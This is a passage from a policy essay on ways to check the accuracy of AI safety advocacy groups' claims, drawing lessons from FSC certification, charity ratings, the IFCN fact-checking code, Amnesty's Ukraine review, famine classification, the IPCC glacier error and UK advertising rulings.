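The standard is much stricter about claims to comply with it than about other public statements. An agency that has not been through a recognized verification process may say only that it is working toward applying the standard. This rule requires agencies to substantiate their claims, and it is easy to enforce because HQAI publishes reports on the agencies it has audited. Few of the claims that AI safety groups make can be checked against a similar public record.

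### Timber labels and campaign claims

Environmental certification looks closer to certifying claims, because a label on a plank is a claim about the wood's source. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, writes standards for managing forests. Independent certification companies audit forests against those standards, and an accreditation body checks the companies. Further audits cover the sawmills, paper mills and printers that handle the wood, so that the label on a notebook reflects where the fiber came from.

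ISEAL, an association of sustainability schemes to which the FSC belongs, sets rules for the schemes themselves and does not inspect forests. Its codes of good practice have governed how a scheme consults people before writing a standard, checks compliance, and measures whether it is effective. A certifier of AI safety groups would need similar oversight, since both the groups and the AI companies would suspect it of favoring the other.

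FSC auditors can compare a seller's records with a buyer's, a method that would carry over well to advocacy organizations. If a mill's records show that it sold a customer 500 tons of certified pulp, and the customer's records show only 300, at least one of the records is wrong. An assessor could similarly check ControlAI's count of briefings against lawmakers' diaries, if the lawmakers' offices agreed.

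Most campaign claims can't be checked against an independent record. A timber label repeats one claim on millions of items, and the scheme can spend years settling what it means, whereas an advocacy group publishes new claims every week. Whether those claims mislead depends on their wording and on what the audience already believes. For example, ISEAL's review of 2025 reports that more than 75% of the recommendations it made in its own lobbying informed EU legislation. Checking that would require finding out how ISEAL counted its recommendations, and whether "informed" means that legislators adopted an idea or only received it.

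A certifier could examine how an advocacy group produces its claims and then test a sample of them, but it couldn't approve the claims in advance as if they were a product.

Forestry companies choose and pay the firms that audit them for FSC certification, which gives the auditors a reason to keep their clients happy. Greenpeace International, which helped found the FSC, let its membership end in 2018 because it no longer trusted the scheme to protect forests consistently. Letting AI safety groups shop around for an assessor would create the same conflict of interest.

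### Charity seals and ratings

Raters who work from public records can avoid this because they don't need the charity's consent or its fee. Charity Navigator gives US charities up to four stars, based largely on tax filings. It looks at finances and governance and, where it has the data, at results, leadership and how a charity treats its staff and the people it serves. Candid, which runs the GuideStar database, awards seals from bronze to platinum according to how much information a charity adds to its own profile, so even a platinum seal isn't evidence that what the charity publishes is correct.

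The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, which evaluates charities against a list of standards, is unusual in having had a rule about truth. The fifteenth of the 20 standards it issued in 2003 required appeals and informational materials to be accurate, truthful and not misleading, "both in whole and in part". The words "in whole" cover misleading omissions. A rule like this is easiest to apply to a charity's statements about its own spending and programs, which an evaluator can compare with the charity's accounts. It would be much harder to apply to a claim that no method exists to control superintelligent AI.

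In theory, certification should help donors who cannot judge a charity's quality themselves. Ortmann and Svitkova took this view in *Certification as a Viable Quality Assurance Mechanism in Transition Economies* (2007) but left many questions open, the main one being whether donors pay attention to certification.

*Charity Watchdogs and the Limits of Information-Based Regulation* (Szper and Prakash, 2011) followed 90 nonprofits in Washington State from 2004 to 2007 and found that changes in their Charity Navigator ratings tended not to affect donations. The nonprofits interviewed for the study thought donors relied on familiarity and word of mouth. The sample was small and came from a single state. Ratings at that time were also purely financial, so donors may have been right to ignore them.

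Harris and Neely (2021), in *Determinants and Consequences of Nonprofit Transparency*, found far more encouraging results among more than 6,300 nonprofits in the GuideStar database. Those that earned a seal received 53% more in contributions the following year than those that did not. However, charities choose whether to seek a seal, and Harris and Neely also found that better-governed ones were more likely to be transparent. A charity energetic enough to complete its profile is probably also good at raising money, so the seal may account for only part of the 53% difference.

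*Charity Ratings* (Yörük, 2016) dealt with this problem by comparing charities whose scores fell just above and just below the cutoff for an extra star, which should be alike in other ways. The extra star made no clear difference overall, but it raised contributions to small, little-known charities by about 20%. This seems the most believable of the three results, and it makes sense that a rating is most useful to a donor who has no other information. A good rating might help PauseAI's US branch, but it would hardly matter to the much larger Future of Life Institute.

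All three studies measured money, and none compared what charities published with the facts, so they can't show whether a rating makes an organization more accurate. There is some evidence that charities distort the figures people judge them by. *Expense Misreporting in Nonprofit Organizations* (Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman, 2006) found that some charities that reported no fundraising costs had in fact incurred them. A rating based on such reports would reward the charities that misreported.

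### The International Fact-Checking Network

Fact-checking organizations are the closest match, because their certification covers how they handle evidence. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit, launched its code of principles in September 2016. At first, organizations only had to sign it. The network started vetting them a few months later, after Facebook had made signing a minimum condition for joining its paid fact-checking program, according to the IFCN's *International Fact-Checking Network fact-checkers’ code of principles* (2016).

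The IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* sets out the current version, which has 31 criteria. Fact-checkers must identify their sources in enough detail for a reader to repeat the work. They must use primary sources where suitable ones exist, check the key parts of a claim against more than one source, and present the evidence for and against their conclusion. They must correct mistakes openly and try to make sure that people who saw the original see the correction.

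Several of these rules would suit an AI safety group almost unchanged. If ControlAI had to link its headline about nuclear war to the statement that experts signed, visitors could compare the two. The corrections rule would be just as useful for video, where viewers of a mistaken clip are unlikely to visit the group's website afterward.

AI safety advocacy groups couldn't join the IFCN itself, because signatories may not advocate for or against any policy, except on transparency and accuracy in public debate. A scheme for advocates would have to drop that rule and rethink the fairness rules. A campaign to ban superintelligence need not give both sides equal space, but it could still read studies with equal care whether or not it likes them, and mention a well-known finding that counts against a specific claim.

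#### How assessment works

The IFCN has charged applicants $200 and paid an external assessor $350 to judge each application. Assessors have expertise in journalism or related fields in the applicant's region. They can ask for changes before making a recommendation, and the application then needs at least six favorable votes from the advisory board to be approved. Rejected applicants can appeal or try again with a new assessor.

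Certifying an advocacy organization for accuracy would cost much less than a humanitarian audit, mainly because the evidence is already on the applicant's website and reviewers don't need to travel. Even PauseAI's US branch could easily afford it.

Outsiders assess the applications, but fact-checkers make the final decision, which brings back some of the weaknesses of a club. According to the IFCN's *Advisory Board*, 15 of the board's members come from certified fact-checking organizations, and up to four are independent members who do not vote on new applications. Members step aside when their own organization comes up. A sister body, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), has applications evaluated blindly but also leaves the final decision to its own governance body, as Full Fact's *International networks* explains. For *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, Gehrke and Heinrich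 (2026) interviewed 16 assessors and board members from the two networks about this work, which researchers had largely overlooked.

#### Refusals, investigations and removals

The IFCN reviewed 226 applications in 2024, including 165 renewals, and certified 116, according to the Poynter article *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*. Reviews were taking about six months on average, so many of the other 110 were probably still under review at the end of the year rather than rejected. *IFCN's Code of Principles Transparency Report for 2020* (Orsek and Ozsoy, 2020) has separate sections on rejected applications and complaints, and reports the criteria that applicants most often failed. But the network publishes only successful applications, so outsiders can see who passed much more easily than who failed.

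The IFCN's *Complaints Policy* sets escalating penalties for certified organizations: a private conversation for minor breaches, then a public statement, suspension, and finally withdrawal of the certificate. An organization that loses its certificate must wait at least two years to reapply. The IFCN leaves complaints about particular fact checks to the fact-checker and any press regulator in the country concerned.

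A case from 2019 illustrates the difference. Health Feedback, a site where scientists review medical claims, had rejected an anti-abortion group's claim that abortion is never medically necessary, and the group's supporters accused it of bias. The IFCN (2019) sent the site's editor a questionnaire and had its staff and board review the answers. It concluded that Health Feedback should have told readers that two people who reviewed the evidence held positions in advocacy organizations. The board could reach this finding about disclosure without deciding whether the medical claim was true.

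Losing a certificate can hurt an organization even when nobody has found that it breached the certifier's standards. In August 2023, during the campaign for Australia's referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, Meta suspended the Melbourne fact-checker RMIT FactLab from its fact-checking program after critics pointed out that FactLab's certificate from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) had expired. Meta had power over FactLab because it could stop the payments. In the AI safety field, only the large philanthropies have similar power over advocacy groups.

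#### The network in 2025 and 2026

Tying certification to one company's money gave fact-checkers a reason to join, but it also made them dependent on that company. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end the program in the United States. Meta's share of fact-checkers' revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, according to the IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 certified organizations. About three-quarters of them described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. Yet organizations haven't abandoned the certificate. The network had 182 members at the time of the survey, the same number as in its previous annual report.

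Certification has not protected members from political attack either. One in five faced lawsuits in 2025, up from 16.4% the year before, and nearly three in ten reported government pressure, restrictions or interference. The IFCN objected in a statement on US visa bans that the Trump administration was punishing European officials and civil society leaders for their work on information integrity. *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) quotes the network's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, on attacks by politicians who want to escape accountability for false messages.

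Attackers sometimes use the information that good standards call for. In October 2026, Albanian media outlets ran articles questioning the funding and independence of Faktoje, a certified fact-checker, based on financial statements that it publishes voluntarily. EFCSN's *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026) condemns the articles as a coordinated campaign that took the figures out of context. An AI safety group that published its briefing log or corrections list could expect similar attacks from its opponents. Publishing might still be worthwhile, because a visible record of fixing mistakes helps a group answer false accusations.

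The statement also shows a certifier taking its member's side in a public dispute. A certifier that campaigns for its members will find it awkward to discipline them, even if EFCSN is right about Faktoje. The IFCN has a similar conflict because it sets the standard, gives out grants, and speaks for fact-checkers in public. Just over half of the organizations in its survey received some form of support from it in 2025. A certifier for AI safety groups would be more believable if it did not lobby for them or give them grants.

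### Whether certifiers only measure paperwork

Critics of certification say that assessors check documents because documents are easy to check. A group can quickly write a good corrections policy and pass once an assessor confirms that the policy exists, even if the group's claims are no more accurate than before.

The criticism is fair for charity seals, which depend largely on forms that charities fill in themselves, but less so for humanitarian audits. CHS Alliance warns auditors that a policy isn't enough, even if staff follow it, unless it achieves the intended result. Auditors also interview the people who are supposed to benefit, which can reveal, for example, that villagers have never heard of a complaints hotline that an agency has only on paper.

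Humanitarian certifiers can interview the villagers an aid group serves, but an AI safety group's claims have no equivalent witnesses. A lawmaker who has heard a misleading briefing may well rate it highly, so interviewing the audience would show only how persuasive the group was. A certifier would have to examine the claims themselves to find out whether they were sound.

The IFCN comes closer to this, because its assessors look at how applicants source their published work. A certifier of advocates could go further by picking, say, 20 factual claims at random from a group's website, videos and briefing slides and asking for the evidence behind each one. If one claim in ten goes beyond its evidence, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one such claim. If only one in fifty does, the chance is about 33%. This method would therefore usually catch frequent exaggeration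 but often miss rare cases.

Random selection would also give a little-read blog post the same weight as a video with 10 million views. An assessor could correct for this by adding the group's most widely seen claims to the sample, as humanitarian auditors can when choosing which projects to visit. Private briefings would be harder to assess, because a group could hand over its slides but not what its lobbyist said while showing them.

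Even with a good sample, the assessor has to understand the evidence. Someone with a background in journalism could tell that a headline goes further than the statement it is based on, but judging whether "murder" was a fair word for what happened in Anthropic's experiment takes technical expertise, and $350 pays for little of that expertise.

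## The case for expert review of publications

An assessor judging a whole organization can spend little time on any one claim. In expert review, people who know the subject examine individual claims.

The main argument for expert review is that overclaims tend to be technical. A group with honest staff, a good code and a certificate can still publish a claim its evidence doesn't support, because the people who approved it didn't know enough to notice. An expert who reviews a draft can also get the wording changed before anyone quotes it, while a later reviewer can only establish what went wrong, though often with more time and better access.

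Amnesty International went through both kinds of review over a single press release about the war in Ukraine, and it published an unusually full account of them. Campaigners had hurriedly made a technical accusation against an organization that held much of the evidence, a difficulty that would be familiar to an AI safety group.

### Amnesty's accusation against Ukrainian forces

On August 4, 2022, Amnesty accused Ukrainian forces of endangering civilians by basing soldiers and firing weapons in populated areas, including at schools and hospitals. It said these tactics violated international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. Russia's ambassador to the United Nations said Amnesty had proved what Russia had been saying, according to The New York Times' *Unreleased Report Finds Faults in Amnesty International’s Criticism of Ukraine* (2023). President Volodymyr Zelensky accused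 Amnesty of shifting responsibility from the aggressor to the victim, and the head of Amnesty's Ukraine office resigned.

Amnesty then asked five specialists in the law of war, from universities in Britain, Denmark, Switzerland and the United States, to review whether the release's reading of the law was reasonable and whether its evidence supported its legal conclusions. *Report of the Legal Review Panel on the Amnesty International Press Release* (Gillard, Heller and colleagues, 2023) contains their unanimous answer.

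The panel had far better access than most outside critics get. Amnesty handed over successive drafts, extensive staff emails and the confidential evidence behind the release. The panel interviewed nearly everyone who had worked on the release, including some who strongly opposed it. An Amnesty representative sat in on every interview but did not try to limit the questions. Even so, the panel could not be certain it had received every relevant email, and it could not check what had happened on the ground. It could only judge whether a reasonable person would infer the facts Amnesty reported from the photographs and the researchers' testimony.

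Amnesty's researchers had documented at least 42 instances, in 19 towns and villages, of soldiers operating near civilians, including 22 involving schools and six involving hospitals. The panel found this part of the release reasonably well supported, along with Amnesty's finding that soldiers had not warned civilians living nearby or made specific efforts to evacuate them. It also rejected the most common complaint against Amnesty, that nobody should criticize a country for how it defends itself, because the same rules bind both sides in a war.

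Those facts were not enough to show a violation. The relevant treaty rule requires armies to protect civilians from the dangers of military operations "to the maximum extent feasible", for example by avoiding densely populated areas. Soldiers can therefore be near civilians without breaking the law. Amnesty also had to show that the soldiers could have gone somewhere else that would have served them about as well.

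Amnesty had reasonable evidence that other sites existed, and even staff who doubted the legal conclusion accepted this in many of the cases. But its only evidence that those sites would have been as useful was its own researchers' opinion. An artillery unit may need a particular angle of fire, a radar crew may need a clear line of sight, and troops need shelter, water and roads. Amnesty had no information from the Ukrainian military about why it had put its forces where it did.

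The panel concluded that Amnesty would have been justified in writing that Ukraine "could or might" have violated the law, but not that it had. Amnesty overclaimed even though Ukraine may well have broken the law in some of those towns, which the panel did not rule out.

Gillard and colleagues also questioned Amnesty's use of the words "routinely" and "pattern". Amnesty wrote that Ukrainian forces "routinely" set up bases in schools, because its researchers had found military use at 22 of the 29 schools they visited. The panel presumed that the researchers had gone to schools in or near places that Russian attacks had destroyed, since they were investigating those attacks. Such schools were more likely than others to have had soldiers in them. Readers could take "pattern" to mean that most Ukrainian civilian deaths resulted from where Ukraine put its troops. Amnesty did not intend that meaning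 and had no evidence for it. An AI safety group that collects alarming incidents involving AI agents and calls them a pattern should expect to be asked how it found them.

The release stated as settled law a requirement about warning civilians that the treaty does not expressly impose on a defending army. The panel thought Amnesty's interpretation could be reasonable, but Amnesty should have told readers it was an interpretation.

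### How the claim passed internal review

Amnesty already had a review process, with a first review, a legal review and a final review. Some of its staff had raised serious reservations that largely matched what the legal panel later found. Amnesty International's *Ukraine Organizational Report*, which its international board compiled from the panel's work and a separate inquiry into the decision-making, explains why those staff did not prevail.

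The three stages overlapped. Amnesty's legal staff received the draft while members of its crisis team were still commenting on it, and people later disagreed about who was responsible for approving it at each point. Reviewers often emailed their objections to one or two colleagues, and nobody kept a central list. Several later reviewers, including the secretary general, Agnès Callamard, read the draft without knowing what earlier reviewers had disputed. Amnesty's rules made this likely because they let the manager who received an objection decide whether to tell anyone else.

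Callamard's seniority made it harder to object. On July 12, she emailed the researchers to congratulate them and stress the importance of their findings. Staff in the Ukraine office took this to mean that the main decisions had already been made. They did not see the text until July 22, when it was nearly final. Colleagues had kept them at a distance partly to protect them, so that they could truthfully deny involvement.

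The release contained a plain error that Amnesty's Evidence Lab, which analyzes satellite images, had already caught. One sentence implied that satellite images confirmed the presence of soldiers near civilians, but the images actually confirmed destruction around places where researchers had seen soldiers themselves. The Lab had asked colleagues to remove the sentence or move it elsewhere in the text.

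The format did more damage than any one decision. Amnesty limits extended press releases to 1,700 words, so reviewers could add a qualification only by cutting something else. After the first rough draft, a communications staffer wrote the text with very little input from the legal adviser. Nobody had written an internal memo setting out the law and how the evidence met each part of it. Amnesty chose the short form because it wanted to publish quickly, and because staff considered Ukraine's conduct minor next to Russia's war crimes and wanted to save their time for those. That view of the war was reasonable, but the accusation still needed more care than it got.

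Amnesty also gave Ukraine little chance to supply the missing evidence. The head of the Ukraine office argued on July 14 for seeking a response, and colleagues agreed the next day, but Amnesty did not email the defense ministry until July 27. It asked for a reply by August 3. That day an intermediary reported that the ministry was too busy to answer before publication, and Amnesty went ahead without a response. The panel found no particular urgency to publish, since Human Rights Watch had published similar findings two weeks earlier.

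All this weakens the simplest argument for expert review, that organizations make mistakes because nobody qualified has read the draft. Qualified people read this draft, but they had no way to make the final approvers see their objections and answer them. An outside expert whose comments went into the same email threads might have fared no better.

The board's recommendations mostly deal with this. They include a log of serious objections and how colleagues dealt with each one, visible to everyone who later approves the text. Staff would have a confidential way to raise a dispute outside their own chain of managers, and Amnesty would consider bringing in outside lawyers for some publications. It would also avoid reporting on human rights in a press release without a fuller document to support it. The log would be the easiest of these for an AI safety group to copy. Even PauseAI's US branch,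 with its unpaid officers, could keep a shared document in which every objection to a draft needs a written answer before the draft goes out.

### The leak and the follow-up

The legal panel finished its report on February 2, 2023. On April 27, The New York Times revealed that Amnesty's board had held it for months without releasing it. According to a person familiar with the matter, the board had used it only as one source for an internal document on lessons learned. Amnesty posted the report the next day, as Savage (2023), the reporter who broke the story, noted on Twitter. Amnesty's Dutch branch urged the board to accept the findings in full and without reservation in its statement *Verklaring Amnesty International Nederland over onderzoek Oekraïne-persbericht*.

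The same person told the Times that Amnesty had lobbied the panel to soften its wording, and that the panel had changed "not substantiated" to "not sufficiently substantiated" in one place. The panel disclosed that Amnesty had commented on a draft, and said it had accepted those comments only as far as it saw fit. The new phrase is arguably more accurate, because Amnesty did have some evidence. But an organization that privately negotiates the text of its own review, and then doesn't publish it, gives people good reason to suspect the worst. *The Expert Panel's Review of Amnesty International's Allegations of Ukrainian IHL Violations* (2023), a commentary published on Articles of War, a West Point website about the law of war, praised the panel's work but called the failure to publish it highly disappointing, especially from a group that often criticizes governments for secrecy.

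It is harder to establish what Amnesty changed. Amnesty International wrote in *Accountable Now 2022* (2024), its yearly report to the successor to the INGO Accountability Charter, that it had accepted the recommendations and immediately used some of them in its work on the war in Sudan. It had set up a tracker for them, and senior leaders now supervised the follow-up to this and other organizational reviews. Changes to approvals and quality assurance, which mattered most for accuracy, were still under way. Amnesty's account of the follow-up did not mention the log of objections or new rules on seeking a response from those it accuses.

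Outsiders did not look much further. Accountable Now's *Independent Review Panel Feedback* (2023) commended Amnesty for publishing the reviews but did not mention the earlier leak. It repeated Amnesty's statement about Sudan and asked for more detail on how affected people's views had shaped the action plans. Amnesty International's *2023 Impact and Progress Report* (2024) does not mention the Ukraine review. The closest entry is a pilot scheme for mediating conflicts within the movement, which may or may not have come from the recommendations.

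Amnesty therefore set up some ways to carry out the recommendations and reported applying a few of them. None of these documents shows that a reviewer's objection would now reach the person who gives final approval. Staff had told the inquiry that earlier reviews had not really changed how Amnesty worked, and they hoped this one would be different.

### The Famine Review Committee

Amnesty called in its experts after the damage was done, but in famine monitoring, outside experts routinely review the gravest claims. UN agencies, aid groups and governments rate hunger on a five-phase scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), whose worst phase is famine. Analysts who follow the country make the first assessment. If they conclude that an area is in famine, or cannot agree, a small group of independent specialists called the Famine Review Committee examines the evidence.

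The committee applies three numerical thresholds. In a famine, at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease. Because wars often make it impossible to count deaths, the rules allow a finding of famine "with reasonable evidence" when the data clearly pass two of the thresholds and analysts can reasonably infer that the situation has passed the third. Amnesty could have used a similar middle category for its claim about Ukraine.

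Governments put heavy pressure on the system. Sudan suspended its participation in December 2024, just before the committee reported that famine had spread to more areas. Israel rejected the committee's August 2025 finding of famine in Gaza Governorate and demanded a retraction. But in June 2024 the same committee had declined to endorse an assessment by FEWS NET, a US-funded early-warning network, suggesting that famine might already be under way in northern Gaza. The committee thought the evidence, particularly on food supplies, was too uncertain. It is much harder to dismiss reviewers as alarmists when they have rejected an alarming claim before.

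AI safety groups have no agreed thresholds for a claim such as "AI poses an extinction risk", so a committee could not rule on it in the same way. A coalition could still copy the trigger by agreeing that a few kinds of claim, such as an accusation that a company broke the law, always go to outside reviewers, and leaving everything else to the groups' own staff. This would keep the cost down and focus outside review on the claims where an error would do the most harm.

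### The date for the Himalayan glaciers

Even an enormous review can miss a bad claim. In 2005 a report by the environmental group WWF on glaciers in Nepal, India and China warned that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 if they kept shrinking at the current rate. The date came from a scientist's speculation in a 1999 New Scientist article. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, repeated the date in its own report, cited WWF, and called the likelihood "very high".

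The IPCC sends its drafts to outside experts and governments, who submit thousands of comments. Japan's government asked how certain the statement about the glaciers was. The IPCC did not properly address the question and left the date in. Glaciologists later pointed out that ice hundreds of meters thick could not melt that fast. In January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret and acknowledged that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence. WWF also published a correction to its report.

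The IPCC, a far larger organization than Amnesty, failed in much the same way. A reviewer asked a good question, and nobody made sure the authors answered it. Later in 2010, the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national science academies, examined the IPCC's procedures and recommended stronger oversight of how authors respond to reviewers. The IPCC tightened its guidance on sources that had not been peer-reviewed, and in 2011 it adopted a formal procedure for handling reports of possible errors and publishing corrections.

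In 2007, the IPCC cited a WWF report for the mistaken claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. WWF's part in the error should concern campaigners as much as the IPCC's. Its report had a modest audience until the citation gave the date the IPCC's authority. Opponents of climate policy then used the error for years to cast doubt on research unrelated to glaciers. An AI safety group's mistaken claim could do similar damage if a parliamentary committee or government adviser repeated it without checking its source.

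### Review at AI policy organizations

Some AI policy researchers already send their work to outside reviewers. GovAI, a nonprofit that studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, puts its reports through double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers are not supposed to know each other's identities. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) goes further by including a second set of estimates alongside the author's own.

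Righetti estimated that if AI could coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody took further precautions, the annual probability of one person or a very small group causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, then put their own numbers into the same model. Their median estimates were 0.1% without such AI and 0.6% with it.

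The two sets of figures are close, given how uncertain everyone was, but the gap could matter to an advocate. Righetti's estimate implies about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which the report values at roughly $100 billion, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework counts a harm as severe. The reviewers' medians imply about 6,000 more deaths, or around $50 billion at the same value per death. A campaigner who wrote that experts put this risk above OpenAI's threshold would be describing Righetti's estimate but not the reviewers' typical answer, which readers can see only because the report includes both.

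Readers learn much less from ordinary peer review. A reader of a GovAI report learns that reviewers saw it, but not what they objected to or whether the author agreed. Anonymity is also difficult in a small field. Righetti thanks two peer reviewers by name and also lists one of them among the people whose discussions and interviews informed the work. This is not improper, but a reviewer who has already talked to the author about a project may guess who wrote the report, and may have come to share some of its assumptions.

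The journal Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance has at least two people review each paper anonymously, according to its *Review process*. Reviewers may be members of the journal's editorial board, but at least one report has to come from outside. An advocacy group could adopt the same minimum for its longer publications as a partial check on accuracy.

There is little public evidence on whether AI safety campaign groups have outsiders check their reports, videos or briefing slides. Amnesty's review process is unusually well documented for a campaign group, mainly because it failed publicly.

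Campaign groups also publish in formats that are hard to peer review. GovAI's report is well over a hundred pages long and sets out its reasoning step by step, so a reviewer can find the weak steps. A video script or one-page statement leaves out most of the reasoning behind its conclusions. The legal panel faced the same difficulty with Amnesty's release and had to reconstruct the argument from emails and interviews. Before asking anyone to review a video, a group would need to write down the evidence for each claim in it, and would probably catch some of its own overclaims while doing so.

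### Delay, shared outlook and evidence reviewers cannot check

Campaigners often object that review is slow. The legal panel delivered its final report six months after Amnesty's release, and Righetti's work drew on a year of discussions and interviews. A group that wants to comment on a Senate bill before Thursday's vote can't wait that long. Waiting can also lead to deaths. By common estimates, about half the people who died in Somalia's 2011 famine were already dead when the UN declared it.

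But Amnesty could have made the biggest correction it needed, writing that Ukraine "could or might" have broken the law, without new research or delay. The main drawback was that more careful language might get less media coverage, as Amnesty's board accepted. AI safety groups face the same choice every time they write a headline, and a group that believes human survival is at stake will find it hard to choose the duller one. The need for speed is a good reason to keep review quick, perhaps by giving one outside expert a day to respond, but it doesn't excuse a categorical claim that the evidence can't support.

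Reviewers who share the authors' outlook are a more serious problem. People who know enough to review a claim about AI risk usually have an opinion on the subject, and many have worked with or taken money from the same few organizations. They may catch a wrong number but miss an assumption they share with the authors. The law of war is also a small field. The commentator in Articles of War personally knew all five members of Amnesty's panel and thought, when they were chosen, that the panel leaned slightly toward humanitarian concerns and could have used more military experience.

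That commentator had already called Amnesty's accusations irresponsible, judging from the published text alone, and agreed with the panel's main conclusions. This is some reassurance that the panel's outlook did not decide the result. It also shows that a knowledgeable outsider could spot the overclaim without seeing internal emails. With its greater access, the panel could also find that Amnesty's underlying facts were sound and describe the warnings Amnesty had received from its own staff.

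An AI safety group could reduce the problem by choosing at least one reviewer who rejects its conclusions. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely would be the best person to ask whether a headline misstates what the experts signed. Such a reviewer would probably never approve of the campaign, but the group would only need to know whether the evidence supports the claim, and to publish any remaining disagreement. It should also agree in advance on a date for releasing the review, so that nobody can delay an unwelcome one.

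Reviewers cannot verify some evidence on their own. Amnesty left details out of its release partly because Russia might have used them to find targets, though the panel was not entirely persuaded that this explained how little detail there was. AI safety groups also need to keep some information secret, such as the name of an employee who describes an accident inside a company. The signatories of the September 2026 letter to the Senate wrote that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. A reviewer could read an insider's documents in confidence, as the panel read Amnesty's files, and judge whether they would support that claim if they were genuine. Usually only the company could confirm that the documents were genuine, so a careful group would ask it before publishing, allow it a realistic time to answer, and tell readers what remained unconfirmed.

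## The case for a complaints body that rules on facts

Amnesty chose its own reviewers, set their questions and held back their report until a newspaper revealed it. Ukraine, which Amnesty had accused, could neither start the review nor demand the result. Under a complaints system, anyone who thought a campaign claim was wrong could take it to a standing panel. The group that made the claim would have to show its evidence, and the panel would publish a ruling even if the group objected.

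The main advantage of a complaints body is that complainants look for errors. A certifier who samples 20 claims may miss the one that matters, but a company accused of breaking the law will study every word of the accusation and often has the evidence to check it. AI safety groups could also file complaints about false claims by industry lobbyists.

Britain has a body of this kind for advertising. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the advertising industry set up in 1962 and pays for, has ruled on charities and campaigners as well as on companies.

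### From complaint to ruling

The code that the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence, before an ad appears, for any claim that people are likely to take as objective and that evidence could prove. The ASA can find an ad misleading because the advertiser lacks adequate evidence for its claim, so a complainant doesn't have to show that the claim is false.

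Advertisers need no such evidence for opinions, but they must not present opinions as objective facts. The ASA judges an ad by its likely effect on the audience, whatever the advertiser meant. Advertisers may exaggerate if nobody is likely to take the exaggeration literally. They may not suggest that everyone accepts a claim if informed or scientific opinion on it is significantly divided. ControlAI's statement that "no method exists to contain or control such a system" would need a qualification if a significant share of experts disagreed.

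The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) can act on a single complaint, and complaining is free, according to its *Complaints and investigations*. About 80% of complaints raise no issue under the rules. The ASA settles many of the rest informally by getting the advertiser to agree to change the ad. In a formal investigation, the advertiser usually has seven working days to respond and must send full copies of any studies it relies on, with the relevant sections highlighted. Staff draft a recommendation, both sides comment on it, and the ASA Council, which acts as an independent jury, decides. Either side then has 21 days to ask an Independent Reviewer to look for a serious flaw or consider new evidence.

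The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) cannot fine anyone. An advertiser that loses a case must change or withdraw the ad, and if it refuses, the ASA asks publishers not to carry it. The ASA can also refer persistent offenders to Trading Standards, which enforces consumer law. The ASA says the vast majority of advertisers comply. A panel for AI advocacy would have no advertising space to withhold, so it would depend on publicity and on how funders and allies reacted to its rulings.

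The code does not apply to claims whose main function is to influence voters in an election or referendum, whoever makes them, according to the Committee of Advertising Practice's *Political advertising*. The committee, which writes the code, decided on this exemption after the 1997 general election. An ad asking the public to support a ban on superintelligence could fall under the code, while one asking them to vote for a candidate who supports the ban would not. The exemption would cover much of the most expensive advertising about AI policy, including most of the two sides' spending on US races.

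British television and radio are stricter. The Advertising Standards Authority notes that a 2003 law bans political advertising there, including campaigns to influence legislation.

### The death toll in Darfur

In November 2006 the Save Darfur Coalition, an American alliance of more than 180 religious, advocacy and humanitarian groups, began an ad campaign about the war in western Sudan. Its ad in Britain, run with the Aegis Trust, a genocide-prevention charity, accused President Omar al-Bashir of unleashing militias on villages and said that after three years "400,000 innocent men, women and children have been killed". The European Sudanese Public Affairs Council (ESPAC), which campaigned against what it considered anti-Sudanese propaganda, complained to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA).

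The ASA upheld the complaint in August 2007. Just World News' *Darfur & the need for care in reporting casualty tolls (again)* quotes the ruling, which accepted that the two groups could express their opinion in strong terms. But the ASA found "a division of informed opinion" about the figure and decided the groups should not have presented it so definitively. It told them to present the figure as opinion in future and advised them to name its source. Sudan Tribune's *Ad campaign’s Darfur deaths claim not factual* (2007) reports that the ASA took no further action because the campaign had ended.

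Expert opinion was divided. In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office asked a panel of specialists to examine the published estimates of deaths in Darfur. Alex de Waal, a famine scholar invited to join the panel, writes in African Arguments' *Deaths in Darfur* that the panel had most confidence in a study toward the lower end of the range and least in the high estimates by John Hagan and Eric Reeves. De Waal's own best guess was about 200,000 deaths beyond what would normally have occurred, with a good deal of uncertainty. A paper that Hagan co-wrote in Science in September 2006 gave a range of 170,000 to 255,000 but said the true number might be much higher.

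The Aegis Trust's chief executive, James Smith, wrote in *Khartoum apologists-Don’t exaggerate; only 200,000 murdered in Darfur* (2007) that there would have been little argument if the ad had said "up to 400,000 have died as a result of the violence". This wording also fixes a problem the ASA's finding did not address. The ad said 400,000 people "have been killed", but de Waal points out that nobody claimed most of the dead had died by violence. Adding "up to" but keeping "killed" would still have misled readers, because hunger and disease caused most of the deaths, and stopping them takes different policies from stopping massacres.

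Reeves, whose own estimate was above 450,000, made a more basic objection in *How Many Deaths in Darfur?* (2007), arguing that the figure of 400,000 is "far more than mere 'opinion'" even if nobody can demonstrate it. He has a point, because an estimate derived from data and stated assumptions differs from a personal view. Labelling it opinion, as the ASA instructed, gave readers less information than they needed. The ASA's advice to name the source was more useful, since readers could then find out how the researcher reached the number. A panel on AI claims should have a separate category for estimates and require groups to give the range and the source.

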